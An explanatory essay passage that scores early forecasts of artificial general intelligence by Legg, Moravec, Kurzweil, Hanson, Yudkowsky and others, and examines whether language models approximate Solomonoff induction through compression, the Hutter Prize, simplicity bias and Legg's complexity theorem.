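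In at least one case, researchers derived a useful method from a mathematical ideal, much as Hutter had hoped to do. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues studied networks in the limit of infinite width and worked out how training settings should change as a network grows. In 2022 they reported choosing settings on a model with 40 million parameters and transferring them to one with 6.7 billion. Choosing the settings took 7% as much computation as training the large model once. Their theory describes networks that people were already building, whereas AIXI is a definition of the best possible agent and offers little guidance on how to approach it. The other successful theories were similarly narrow. Each covered one part of the system, such as how to measure an error or which way to move a weight, and researchers still had to design the whole by experiment.

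### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation" had been the most effective by a large margin. In his account, researchers tend to build their own knowledge into a program because that helps within the few years of a typical project. Meanwhile, the price of computation falls, and methods that can use more of it overtake the handcrafted ones. His examples include chess, where massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game, and speech recognition, where statistical learning replaced methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

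The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, pointing out that people had built into convolutional networks the important knowledge that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. People also chose the designs and assembled the training data, so human effort had moved rather than disappeared. The later findings on data support this last point, but his first example has held up less well. In 2020, researchers at Google applied a transformer with very little such built-in knowledge to images. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images and better after training on 300 million, which is the pattern Sutton described.

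Language models are an awkward case for both sides. They make very good use of more computation, but they learn from text that people wrote, and Sutton himself has doubted that they are an example of his "bitter lesson". Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks fits the lesson better, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts.

The theory-first researchers had avoided the mistake Sutton described, which was building human knowledge into AI systems. AIXI contains no human knowledge about chess or speech, and its only components are search and learning, the two methods he recommends. But its computable version, AIXItl, gains little from more computation. A thousandfold increase lets it consider programs only ten bits longer. By Chinchilla's published constants, the same increase removes about two-thirds of a language model's reducible loss.

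## Whose forecasts fared better?

In the 2000s, some of the theory-first researchers' rivals came closer to predicting how much computing power and data would matter to AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing power. Other researchers looked to the brain for a design, and a small group kept working on neural networks, which most of the field ignored. The economist Robin Hanson expected a machine's knowledge to matter more than its architecture.

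### Extrapolating computing power

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that replacing the human retina would take about 10^9 operations per second, and he multiplied this by 10,000 to cover the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach the total, 10^13, before 2010 and personal computers to reach it by 2030. These dates relied on Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

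Moravec was right about the hardware. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^13 operations per second in 2002, but no machine of 2010 had anything like a human mind. One reason he was wrong about that is that he allowed for the computing needed to run a mind but not to train one. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so a computer with Moravec's speed and enough memory could write nearly 30 tokens a second. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would have taken the same computer about a thousand years. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who has written at length about scaling, also faults Moravec for neglecting training. He still rates Moravec's record as pretty good, though he thinks Moravec was too optimistic about robots and tended to expect things too early.

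Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person and has to decide which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. The bet Kurzweil made on his prediction in 2002 requires hours of questioning and runs until 2029. His date looks good, but he expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, and language models were not developed that way.

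### Legg's forecast for 2025

Legg based his forecast on hardware trends and neuroscience. In his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly human level. His mean was 2028, because he also gave some weight to the 2030s, and his 90% range was 2018 to 2036. He did not mention AIXI. He had been predicting 2025 for ten years, since about the time Hutter introduced AIXI, so the theory can have had little influence on the date.

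Legg forecast that the fastest supercomputer would reach 10^18 operations per second by 2020. The fastest machine that year reached 4.4 × 10^17 on the same test, and the first to pass 10^18 came in 2022. Legg concluded that computing power would probably no longer be the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He wrote that more power would still help them search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones. Three years before AlexNet, he also noticed a paper in which researchers used graphics cards to train large deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors could. Deep belief networks were many-layered neural networks that Hinton and colleagues had introduced in 2006.

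Legg looked to neuroscience for clues about which algorithms to look for. He had been surprised by how much researchers knew about reward in the brain, which seemed to use temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes DQN's Q-learning. He took this as a hint that reinforcement learning belonged in a design for AGI, though some people had told him it was irrelevant. He was much less hopeful about the cortex and suspected that neuroscientists who studied it would be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce generative models powerful enough to do the cortex's job within ten years.

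Legg's guess fits GPT-2 and GPT-3 fairly well in both outcome and timing. Both are generative models of sequences, though neither does everything the cortex does. The methods he expected to produce such models, including deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, did not lead directly to GPT-2 or GPT-3.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, objected in the comments that to justify a 90% range of only 18 years, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed neuroscience, AGI and hardware trends together, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted his sample was probably biased. Shulman's objection was reasonable, and Legg's range later grew. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In 2009 he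 had given it a more than 90% chance by 2036.

On the last day of 2011 Legg repeated his mode and mean, and described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a bell curve with a long tail of late dates. Starting from that day, the curve puts about half its probability before the end of 2026, so the forecast has neither failed nor clearly come true. Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and solve simple problems, including new ones. The nearest match is probably DeepMind's Gato, a single network from 2022 that played Atari games, described pictures, held conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but could not hear and came over two years after Legg's deadline. Some people think a determined team could have built something similar by 2019, since separate systems already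 had most of the abilities.

Gwern wrote in 2023 that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg had been wrong about important things. He was referring to Legg's enthusiasm for neuroscience. DeepMind, he wrote, had since abandoned most of its brain-inspired research, and biology had little influence on the transformer. This is slightly unfair to Legg, who in 2009 already expected machine learning to overtake neuroscience's work on the cortex. Legg was also right about the importance of reinforcement learning, although its later success with language models depended on networks first trained on text.

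The date at which Legg's forecast comes true could shift by several years depending on whether "roughly human level" means minimal or full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now separates minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which can also achieve exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. His central date has hardly moved in 17 years. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

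### Neural-network researchers

In 2007 many machine-learning researchers preferred kernel machines, which classify a new example by measuring its similarity to stored training examples. That year, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun argued in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* that such methods could not reach AI because they have too few layers. One of their examples was parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit reverses the answer, so the most similar strings always have the opposite answer. A standard kernel machine has to store at least half of all possible strings, which for 20 bits means more than 500,000. A network with several layers can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, using only a few dozen units.

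This argument was also theoretical, but it compared designs that people could build. It covered only what a network can represent, not what it can learn, and gradient descent often fails to learn parity in practice. Bengio and LeCun expected images and language to have a layered structure that deep networks can both represent and learn, and they were right.

They were less successful at choosing a training method. Hinton's 2006 method, which Bengio's group extended, trained one layer at a time on unlabelled data before any training with labels. AlexNet skipped this step and trained all its layers together on labelled photographs. The broader idea of starting with unlabelled data returned in a different form with GPT.

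In *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Bengio wrote that AI-level tasks would need much larger models, because AI means understanding the world about as well as people do. He worried that gradient descent would be hard to spread over many machines, because each update has to wait for the one before. Engineers later got around much of this by dividing the examples for each update among many chips. The forecast about model size was easier to make than the one of 2007, because AlexNet had already won the ImageNet contest by 2013. None of these papers gave a date for human-level AI.

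### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 Hanson, who had been an AI researcher for nine years, and Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether one AI might suddenly improve itself until it outclassed the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, a live debate from 2011, and later essays. A 2023 review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, scores each prediction by whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened next. The reviewer concludes that Hanson probably did a little better.

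Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how large a team it would take to build general AI. Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement adding some deep insights of their own to published work, and in 2011 he guessed that about ten insights were still missing. Hanson answered that useful tools usually need thousands of small improvements from a large community. Hanson was right about team size, as the computing budgets of today's leading companies show. But Yudkowsky has a better case about insights than the review allows, because most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated came from the transformer, a single invention by eight people. Its inventors published it, however, so the advantage spread to everyone.

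Yudkowsky gave computing power a minor role. His "very rough eyeball estimate" was that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996, because he thought evolution had designed the brain badly. Hanson said that most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously, which describes AlexNet well. A desktop with two graphics cards that impressed Legg in 2009 could do 10^13 operations per second, and at that rate it would have needed a thousand years to train GPT-3. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that today's algorithms could have achieved a lot on 2008 hardware. They may be right, and nobody has shown that a human-level program for a 1996 desktop is impossible. But Yudkowsky also expected the first general AI to come from better algorithms without much hardware, and progress since 2012 has depended on much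 more hardware.

The evidence on data, which Hanson called "content", is less one-sided. Hanson thought an AI would need much of the knowledge that civilisation has built up, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough architecture could do without most of it. Yudkowsky later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go without any human games in 2017 and surpassed every earlier player. Hanson called this weak evidence because his view had always allowed for narrow tools of that kind. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a more complicated video game, did start from human games. OpenAI's program for Dota 2 learned by playing itself, though *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* mistakenly says that it also started from human games.

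Language models are stronger evidence for Hanson because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and much of their progress has come from improvements in that text. But he was wrong about how AI systems would acquire human knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been typing facts and logical rules into a database since the 1980s, and he expected serious AI projects to import that database if knowledge mattered as much as Cyc's founder believed. Yudkowsky called most of Cyc "bogus", and no leading system uses it. Since 2024, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has let models go beyond what they learned from text, which shifts the balance of evidence somewhat towards Yudkowsky.

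The main question was how sudden the change would be. Yudkowsky expected a jump within weeks or hours. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. He expected this partly because he thought AI systems with different designs could not easily trade knowledge or improvements, so one system's gains would stay with it. Hanson replied that designs would converge, as they had in other technologies. Designs did converge, and an improvement to the transformer now helps with language, images and speech. Readers of the 2023 review objected that two networks can rarely merge what they know unless they shared their early training. They are right about knowledge, but their objection does not support Yudkowsky's claim about improvements.

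In 2008 Yudkowsky also described a path he considered less likely. Programmers with only partial insight would build a system that did many tasks well but could not redesign itself. They would improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps up to average human ability, and it might already be using huge amounts of hardware. He said that this outcome would count against him to some degree. His description fits the years from 2012 to about 2024 well. He did rule out such a system passing the level of a very smart human and continuing to improve smoothly without an intelligence explosion. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so this part of the debate may be settled soon.

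Yudkowsky did better on some other points. He expected AI to arrive before brain emulation (a detailed scan of a human brain run as software), while Hanson thought emulation slightly more likely to come first. Yudkowsky also argued that a machine able to do biology research could learn many other jobs, whereas he took Hanson to expect a world of specialised AIs. General-purpose language models fit Yudkowsky's view.

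### A survey of AGI researchers

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at unusual length, but other people working on AGI had expectations too. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI for *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median answers for when a machine would pass the Turing test: a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The respondents disagreed about the order of the milestones, but they agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the others.

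Small differences mean very little in a sample of this size. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a blogger's note on the results, calls it odd that 42% expected a machine to pass the Turing test within 10 to 20 years when only 38% expected one to match a third grader, but nine people gave the first answer and eight gave the second.

Most respondents thought a design combining several approaches was more promising than neural networks, probability theory, mathematical theory or hand-coded knowledge alone. They therefore expected neither AIXI nor a single large network to succeed by itself. When the researchers asked them to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, they moved their forecasts by only a few years. Because of a typing error, some were asked about $1 billion instead, but the answers to either version suggest that they thought progress was limited mainly by ideas. Companies have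 since spent money on that scale on the computing power that most of the gains depended on.

### The scores

The table compares each camp's forecasts with events up to December 2026. Legg has his own row because his 2009 forecast drew on hardware, neuroscience and neural networks. His forecast also represents neuroscience-guided design.

| Camp | Mechanism | Resources | Milestones | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
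| Hutter and Schmidhuber | Wrong: no leading system came from AIXI or provably optimal search | Mixed: Schmidhuber saw how much faster hardware would do | Partly right: one algorithm learned many arcade games, but it was not a version of AIXI | Schmidhuber's naive guess of 2015 was close to the start of deep learning; his 2031 forecast is open |
| Yudkowsky | Mostly wrong: a small team's theory has not produced general AI | Wrong about computing power, mostly wrong about data | Right that AI would precede brain emulation and be general | Wrong in 2001; no firm date in 2008 |
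| Moravec and Kurzweil | Mostly wrong: Kurzweil expected to copy the brain | Right about hardware growth, but Moravec left out training | Kurzweil's Turing test is close or already met, depending on the rules | Moravec too early; Kurzweil's 2029 looks good |
| Legg, 2009 | Partly right: reinforcement learning and generative models, but not by the methods he named | Mostly right | Proto-AGI over two years late and incomplete | Open, but looks good |
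| Bengio, LeCun and Hinton | Right about deep networks, partly wrong about how to train them | Right, though Bengio's clearest statement came in 2013 | Few | None |
| Hanson | Partly right: old methods on better hardware, but not hand-coded knowledge | Right | Wrong to favour brain emulation | No firm date |
| Survey by Baum and colleagues | Mostly wrong: they favoured combined designs | Wrong: they expected little from more money | No agreed order | The median of 2040 for the Turing test looks late |

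The neural-network researchers best predicted the mechanism, but they gave no dates, so their forecasts were the hardest to prove wrong. The people who extrapolated computing power predicted dates better than their knowledge of AI would suggest, which makes sense if hardware determined the rate of progress and several different algorithms could have used it. Theory-first researchers did worst on how to build the machine, the question they knew most about. Schmidhuber's better forecasts were based on the same hardware trends that Moravec and Kurzweil used.

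### Hindsight and independence

These scores depend on judgements made after the event. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes extracting clear predictions from about 700 pages as painful, and readers then disputed several of its verdicts. One reader likened predictions to astrology when people still argue about their meaning after the outcome. Relying on participants' memories of the debate adds to the problem. Yudkowsky later said he had argued to Hanson that people have no special brain area for designing cars, as a hint that simple architectures would generalise widely. The reviewer could not find this argument in the collected debate.

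The choice of forecasters is also biased. Legg's blog post is well known because he later co-founded DeepMind and because his date now looks good. If 20 people each picked a year at random from a century, the chance that at least one of them would land within three years of the right answer is about 77%. In a 1972 poll of 67 people, the median forecast for human-level AI was 50 years away, or 2022. That now looks better than many later forecasts, although none of those polled could have known how it would happen. Legg gave reasons, and some of them held up, so he deserves more credit than a lucky guesser. He also spent the following years working to make his forecast come true, which an outside forecaster could not have done.

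There were also fewer independent forecasts than it seems. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled another group of AGI researchers in 2012 and 2013 and got median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2065, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. These are close to the answers from 2009, although the later poll asked about machines that could do most human professions. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* suggests that such agreement mostly reflects people talking to each other and hearing the same famous predictions. In a comment on Legg's post, a reader called Tim Tyler said his own 2008 estimate matched Legg's to the year. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all extended much the same hardware curve, so their agreement is little more evidence than a single forecast would be.

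## Are language models approximations of Solomonoff induction?

The theory-first researchers did badly at predicting how advanced AI would be built, since no leading system descends from AIXI. Their best defence is that what engineers built matters more than how they arrived at it. Language models learn by predicting text, and Solomonoff induction, which weighs every program that fits the data and favours short ones, is the ideal form of prediction. On this view, engineers found by trial and error the approximation that Hutter had hoped to derive. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), which Hutter co-authored, cautiously suggests that language models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples may be a sign of such an approximation. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) goes further and offers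 a proof. The defence is strong if it means only that good predictors are good compressors, but it weakens as the claim becomes more precise.

### Prediction and compression

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. It stores a message as a number between 0 and 1, and each symbol narrows the range in which that number can lie. Suppose the message is "AB" and the model gives A a probability of 1/2. A narrows the range to its lower half, from 0 to 1/2. After A, the model gives B a probability of 1/4, and B narrows the range to the top quarter of what remains, from 3/8 to 1/2. Every number from 3/8 up to 1/2 begins 0.011 in binary, so the three bits 011 are enough to store the message. A receiver with the same model can repeat the steps to recover "AB".

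By Shannon's formula, a symbol with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, one with 1/4 takes two, and one with 1 in 1,024 takes 10, while a symbol predicted at 99% takes about 0.014. Rounding adds at most two bits to the whole message. A language model's loss measures the average number of bits per symbol, so a lower loss on a text means a shorter file.

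A compressor can also be used to make predictions. If adding an "e" to a text lengthens its compressed file by two bits and adding a "z" lengthens it by seven, the compressor in effect gives "e" 2⁵ = 32 times the probability of "z". In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used the ordinary file compressor gzip in this way to fill in the missing halves of photographs, though the results were very noisy.

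Solomonoff's predictor is the best compressor in a precise sense. Its mixture contains every computable predictor q with a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the length of q's program in bits. The probability S(x) that it gives to a file x is therefore at least 2^−ℓ(q) · q(x), and taking logarithms gives

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

To encode any file, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most ℓ(q) more bits than another predictor q, such as a language model, where ℓ(q) is the length of q as a program. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so Solomonoff's predictor needs at most about 140 gigabytes more than Chinchilla. That difference is negligible for an endless stream of text, but the bound is uninformative for a single encyclopedia, because the encyclopedia itself is smaller than 140 gigabytes.

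### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize, Hutter's contest for compressing Wikipedia, applies this equivalence. Entrants competed on a 100-megabyte file from 2006. In 2020 Hutter raised the file size to one gigabyte and the prize fund to €500,000. Bowery (2020), in *Hutter Prize Goes Big*, estimated that the new file holds about as much text as a person can read in a lifetime.

The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it. The program's size counts because an entrant could otherwise store the encyclopedia inside it. Beating the record by 1% wins 1% of the fund, or €5,000, and smaller improvements win nothing. Entries have to run within about 50 hours on one processor core, with less than 10 gigabytes of memory.

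Alexander Rhatushnyak won the first four prizes and by 2017 had cut the total for the smaller file by 17%, from 18.3 megabytes to 15.3. Progress on the larger file has been slower. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reached 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024, about 5% below the best result of 2019. Their record still stood in April 2026. The listed awards add up to about €38,000.

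Large language models predict Wikipedia better than the programs that have won the Hutter Prize, but they are too big to win it, because a program's size counts toward its score. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern's website, gives the example of a model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text. That model would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings made up for its extra size.

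In the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a list of questions and answers, Hutter describes a way round this:

1. The compressor starts with an untrained network, which takes up little space because a short program can generate its starting weights.
2. The network predicts the next piece of text, and arithmetic coding stores that piece.
3. The network trains on the piece it has just stored, and the process repeats.

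The unpacking program repeats the same training in the same order, so the finished weights don't have to be stored. Fabrice Bellard built a compressor of this kind around a 56-million-parameter transformer. It compressed the one-gigabyte file better than CMIX, the program that the recent winners build on. But it used a graphics processor, and according to Hutter's list, large transformers are too slow for the contest's limits.

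*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* concludes that in 20 years the Hutter Prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI. But *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) names it as the original inspiration for a puzzle-solving program that uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor. Hutter was right that major progress would come from programs that learn the rules of language from text, rather than from thousands of hand-coded rules. He chose an objective very close to the one that later produced GPT-3, but the limits he set excluded the hardware and model sizes that made it successful.

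### Compressing pictures with a language model

Delétang and colleagues, who include Hutter, tested how well language models compress different kinds of data. They used a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The models saw only 2,048 bytes at a time and their weights did not change, so they had to pick up the patterns of each kind of data from the bytes they had just seen. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column adds the size of the model or program.

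| Compressor | Text | Photographs | Speech | Text, counting the compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC, made for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

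The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla than its table does, 43.4% on photographs and 16.4% on speech. On both sets of figures, a model trained mainly on text beat compressors designed for images and for sound.

Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its result on text is less impressive than it looks. Its results on photographs and speech are better evidence of generality. Delétang and colleagues' small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of both. Generality therefore seems to come from large models and varied data, and it adds a great deal to the compressed size once the model itself is counted. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) looked for transformers small enough to compete with ordinary compressors when model size is included. It found that even small ones could learn several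 kinds of data, but that they generally did poorly on kinds they had not seen in training.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues used training data to introduce a preference for shorter programs, which standard language model training does not explicitly include. A network with the lowest possible loss makes the same predictions as the mixture of sources that generated its data. Suppose three-quarters of the training sequences that begin 010 continue with a 1. If the network gives 1 a probability of p, its average loss on that bit is −¾ log₂ p − ¼ log₂(1 − p), which is lowest when p = ¾. If the sources are programs made of random bits, the best possible predictions are those of Solomonoff induction.

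The team generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions that can in principle express any computation. They ran each program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and trained networks to predict up to 256 symbols of its output. These limits replace Solomonoff's uncomputable mixture with a computable one.

Larger networks predicted better. In a separate experiment on data from random context trees, the largest transformer matched context tree weighting, the optimal predictor for such data. This is good evidence that a network can learn to behave like a weighted mixture of hypotheses. BrainPhoque had no exact ideal for comparison, only a loose bound, which all the networks beat. Transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better than guessing on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers failed on sequences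 four times as long as those in training, where Solomonoff's predictor would have benefited from the extra data.

Grau-Moya and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee their networks mimic the universality of Solomonoff induction. Their results show that a network can move towards it when trained on samples from Solomonoff's mixture. Language models train on human writing instead, which the team regards as an advantage because it matches the tasks people care about. Much of a language model's success may therefore come from the choice of text.

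### Simplicity bias

Networks might also resemble Solomonoff induction because of how they are built. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave small, untrained networks random weights and recorded which function of seven yes-or-no inputs each one computed. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, so if all were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. But simple functions came up repeatedly. Many settings of the weights produce the same simple function, much as many random strings of bits begin with the same short program.

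This tendency to prefer simple patterns is called simplicity bias. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) uses it to explain why networks with more parameters than training examples can still do well on new data. Wilson compares them to a polynomial with powers of x up to the 15th, fitted with a penalty that is larger for higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is nearly straight, because higher powers increase the penalty without improving the fit. The curve can still bend if the data do. Solomonoff induction is an extreme version of this approach, since it allows every program and penalises long ones.

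Wilson supports the argument with a bound on the error for new examples, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

R ≤ R₀ + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here R is the expected error rate on new examples, R₀ the error rate on the training examples, n the number of training examples, and K the complexity of the trained network in bits, given its architecture. With 50,000 examples, a complexity of 5,000 bits and δ = 5%, the error rate on new examples is at most about 19 percentage points above the training error. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a network with a million parameters gets a useful guarantee if it can be compressed enough, but not if each parameter needs its full 32 bits. For one network with millions of parameters, researchers proved with 95% confidence that it would mislabel at most 16.6% of new pictures in a standard test.

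There is some evidence that size strengthens the bias. Wilson cites findings that larger language models generate sequences of lower complexity, and that larger networks can take up less memory after training than smaller ones. In another experiment, researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data, and that network did nearly as well on new data as one trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent is therefore unlikely to be the only source of the bias.

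However, the bound does not show that networks use Solomonoff's prior. Wilson points out that the bound holds for any prior, including one that had no influence on training. Its usefulness also depends on how well someone can compress the network. Delétang and colleagues found that gzip shrank the weights of a transformer with 38 million parameters only to 92% of their original size. A preference for simplicity also helps only if the data are simple in the same way, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) states explicitly.

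Some researchers have tried to make the connection exact. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) estimates the complexity of the weights in 100 trained networks and compares it with that of random weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that a network compresses as well as possible, in the limit of very complex tasks, if it minimises its error plus a suitable penalty on large weights. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) shows why this assumption matters. Its training objective favours a simple solution to an algorithmic task, but standard training methods failed to find that solution from random starting weights.

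### Did Legg's theorem foretell large models?

In 2006 Legg asked whether a simple program could share the generality of Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* he proved that it could not. A program learns to predict a sequence, in his sense, if it eventually stops making errors on it. Legg's theorem is that any program able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof is short:

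1. Take any computable predictor p.
2. Build a sequence by asking p for its prediction at every step and writing down the opposite bit. The predictor is then wrong every time.
3. The program that generates this sequence consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.
4. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. So p has a complexity of at least n, minus a small constant.

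Legg also showed that a predictor of roughly that complexity is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and predicts with one that agrees with the data so far. To avoid waiting forever for programs that get stuck, it needs to store how many of all the programs it runs never stop producing output, which takes about n bits.

Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex applies to the whole learner, and the data it learns from does not count toward its complexity. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters therefore do not confirm the theorem, because even a very large network has low Kolmogorov complexity if a short program can produce it. Bellard's compressor is a small program with no trained weights, yet it grows a network with 56 million parameters as it reads. A finished language model is complex mainly because it has absorbed a great deal of text.

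Another result in the same paper counts even more strongly against this reading. Legg proved that one small predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. For the 100th symbol, that allows more than 10³⁰ steps. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute therefore require a complex predictor, and nothing suggests that language is one of them. The small predictor is too slow to be practical, because at step n it tries all programs of up to n bits. Real models are large because time and data are limited, while Legg's theorem puts no limit on either.

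Legg's practical conclusion has held up better. He wrote that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour", because the theory would become too complex to work with. He also proved that beyond a certain complexity, probably about 1,000 bits, no proof can establish that a particular predictor is that powerful. AI research did become experimental, but researchers turned to experiment because it worked, long before they ran into such limits.

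The theorem also affects which of the ideal predictor's guarantees hold for an approximation. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied predictors with near-minimal loss on a mixture of sources. Suppose a source has a weight of 2^−20 in the mixture, and the predictor's total expected loss is only 0.01 bits above the minimum. The ideal predictor's total squared error on that source is at most about 14, while Li and Teng's upper bound for the near-ideal predictor is about 11,500. The bound is so high because a predictor can make bad predictions after an opening that is very rare in the mixture. This hardly changes its average loss, but if a source always begins with that opening, the predictor makes those errors every time.

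When Li and Teng averaged over all sources by weight, the extra error was only about as large as the extra loss. They suggest this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks and badly in some rare situations. For Solomonoff's full mixture, no computable predictor can keep its extra loss finite over every endless sequence, because Legg showed how to construct, for each predictor, a sequence on which it never stops making errors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports Tom Sterkenburg's related conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. A language model might still do well on the mixture of texts people write, but that is narrower than Solomonoff's guarantee, which covers every computable source.

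### The charge of triviality

Critics can object that any working system counts as an approximation of an ideal that nothing can beat. Any agent that does well in many environments will come closer to AIXI's score on Legg and Hutter's measure. If the first general AI had come from a simulated brain or a database of hand-coded facts, the theory's defenders could have called that an approximation too.

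Wan and Mei conclude that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior, but their proof depends on the choice of universal machine. They combine a trained model with the compressed form of a text to make a program that prints the text, which is therefore one of the programs in Solomonoff's sum. As the model's loss falls, the compressed text gets shorter and the program gains weight in the sum. But if the program had to contain Chinchilla's parameters, it would be more than 10¹² bits long and would have almost no weight. Wan and Mei avoid this by building the trained model into the universal machine, which the theory allows because it leaves the choice of machine open. Someone could build gzip into the machine in the same way, and every improvement to gzip would then count as progress towards Solomonoff induction.

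Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, add that the growing weight of these programs does not show that they come to dominate the sum. The other programs that print the same text might together still contribute more to it. They also note that minimising loss makes a model match its training data, whatever those data are, and that the loss has no term for program length. A network could still learn to favour short programs, but low loss alone does not show that it has.

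Two studies from 2026 tested the idea directly. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) used a very simple universal machine with five kinds of instruction. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and calculated the exact probabilities that a Solomonoff-style predictor limited to those programs would assign. Language models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But in 45 of the 46 set-ups that revealed a model's probabilities, the model's probabilities were further from the exact ones than those of someone pressing keys at random. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their probabilities were no closer to the exact ones.

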